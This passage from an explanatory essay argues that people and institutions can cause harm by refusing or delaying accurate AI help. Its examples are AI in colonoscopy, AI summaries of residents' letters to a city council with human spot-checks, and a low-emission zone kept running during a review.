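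The larger harm may come from refusing accurate help. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, if a clinic did 100 of every 1,000 examinations without AI to keep its doctors in practice, about eight patients would leave with an adenoma that AI would have helped to find. The real number may be lower, since Pedersen and colleagues saw no benefit for experienced doctors. Doctors could also practise on recorded examinations, where missing an adenoma harms nobody.

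A city that refused to use AI on its letters might also do worse. If staff had time to read only the first 500 of the 6,000, they would miss most of what residents had written. An AI summary of all the letters, with people checking a random sample, would probably inform the council better.

Waiting for more evidence can also do harm. London's zone has saved thousands of lives, according to a Guardian report summarised in *Tuesday's Headlines Are a High Facts Zone* (Aued, 2026). If another city's zone works nearly as well, suspending it for a year while the council checks everything could lead to deaths, so the council would do better to keep the zone running during the review. It should also save this procedure for decisions of similar importance. For a dispute over a few parking spaces, a councillor can read the letters and look at the street herself.
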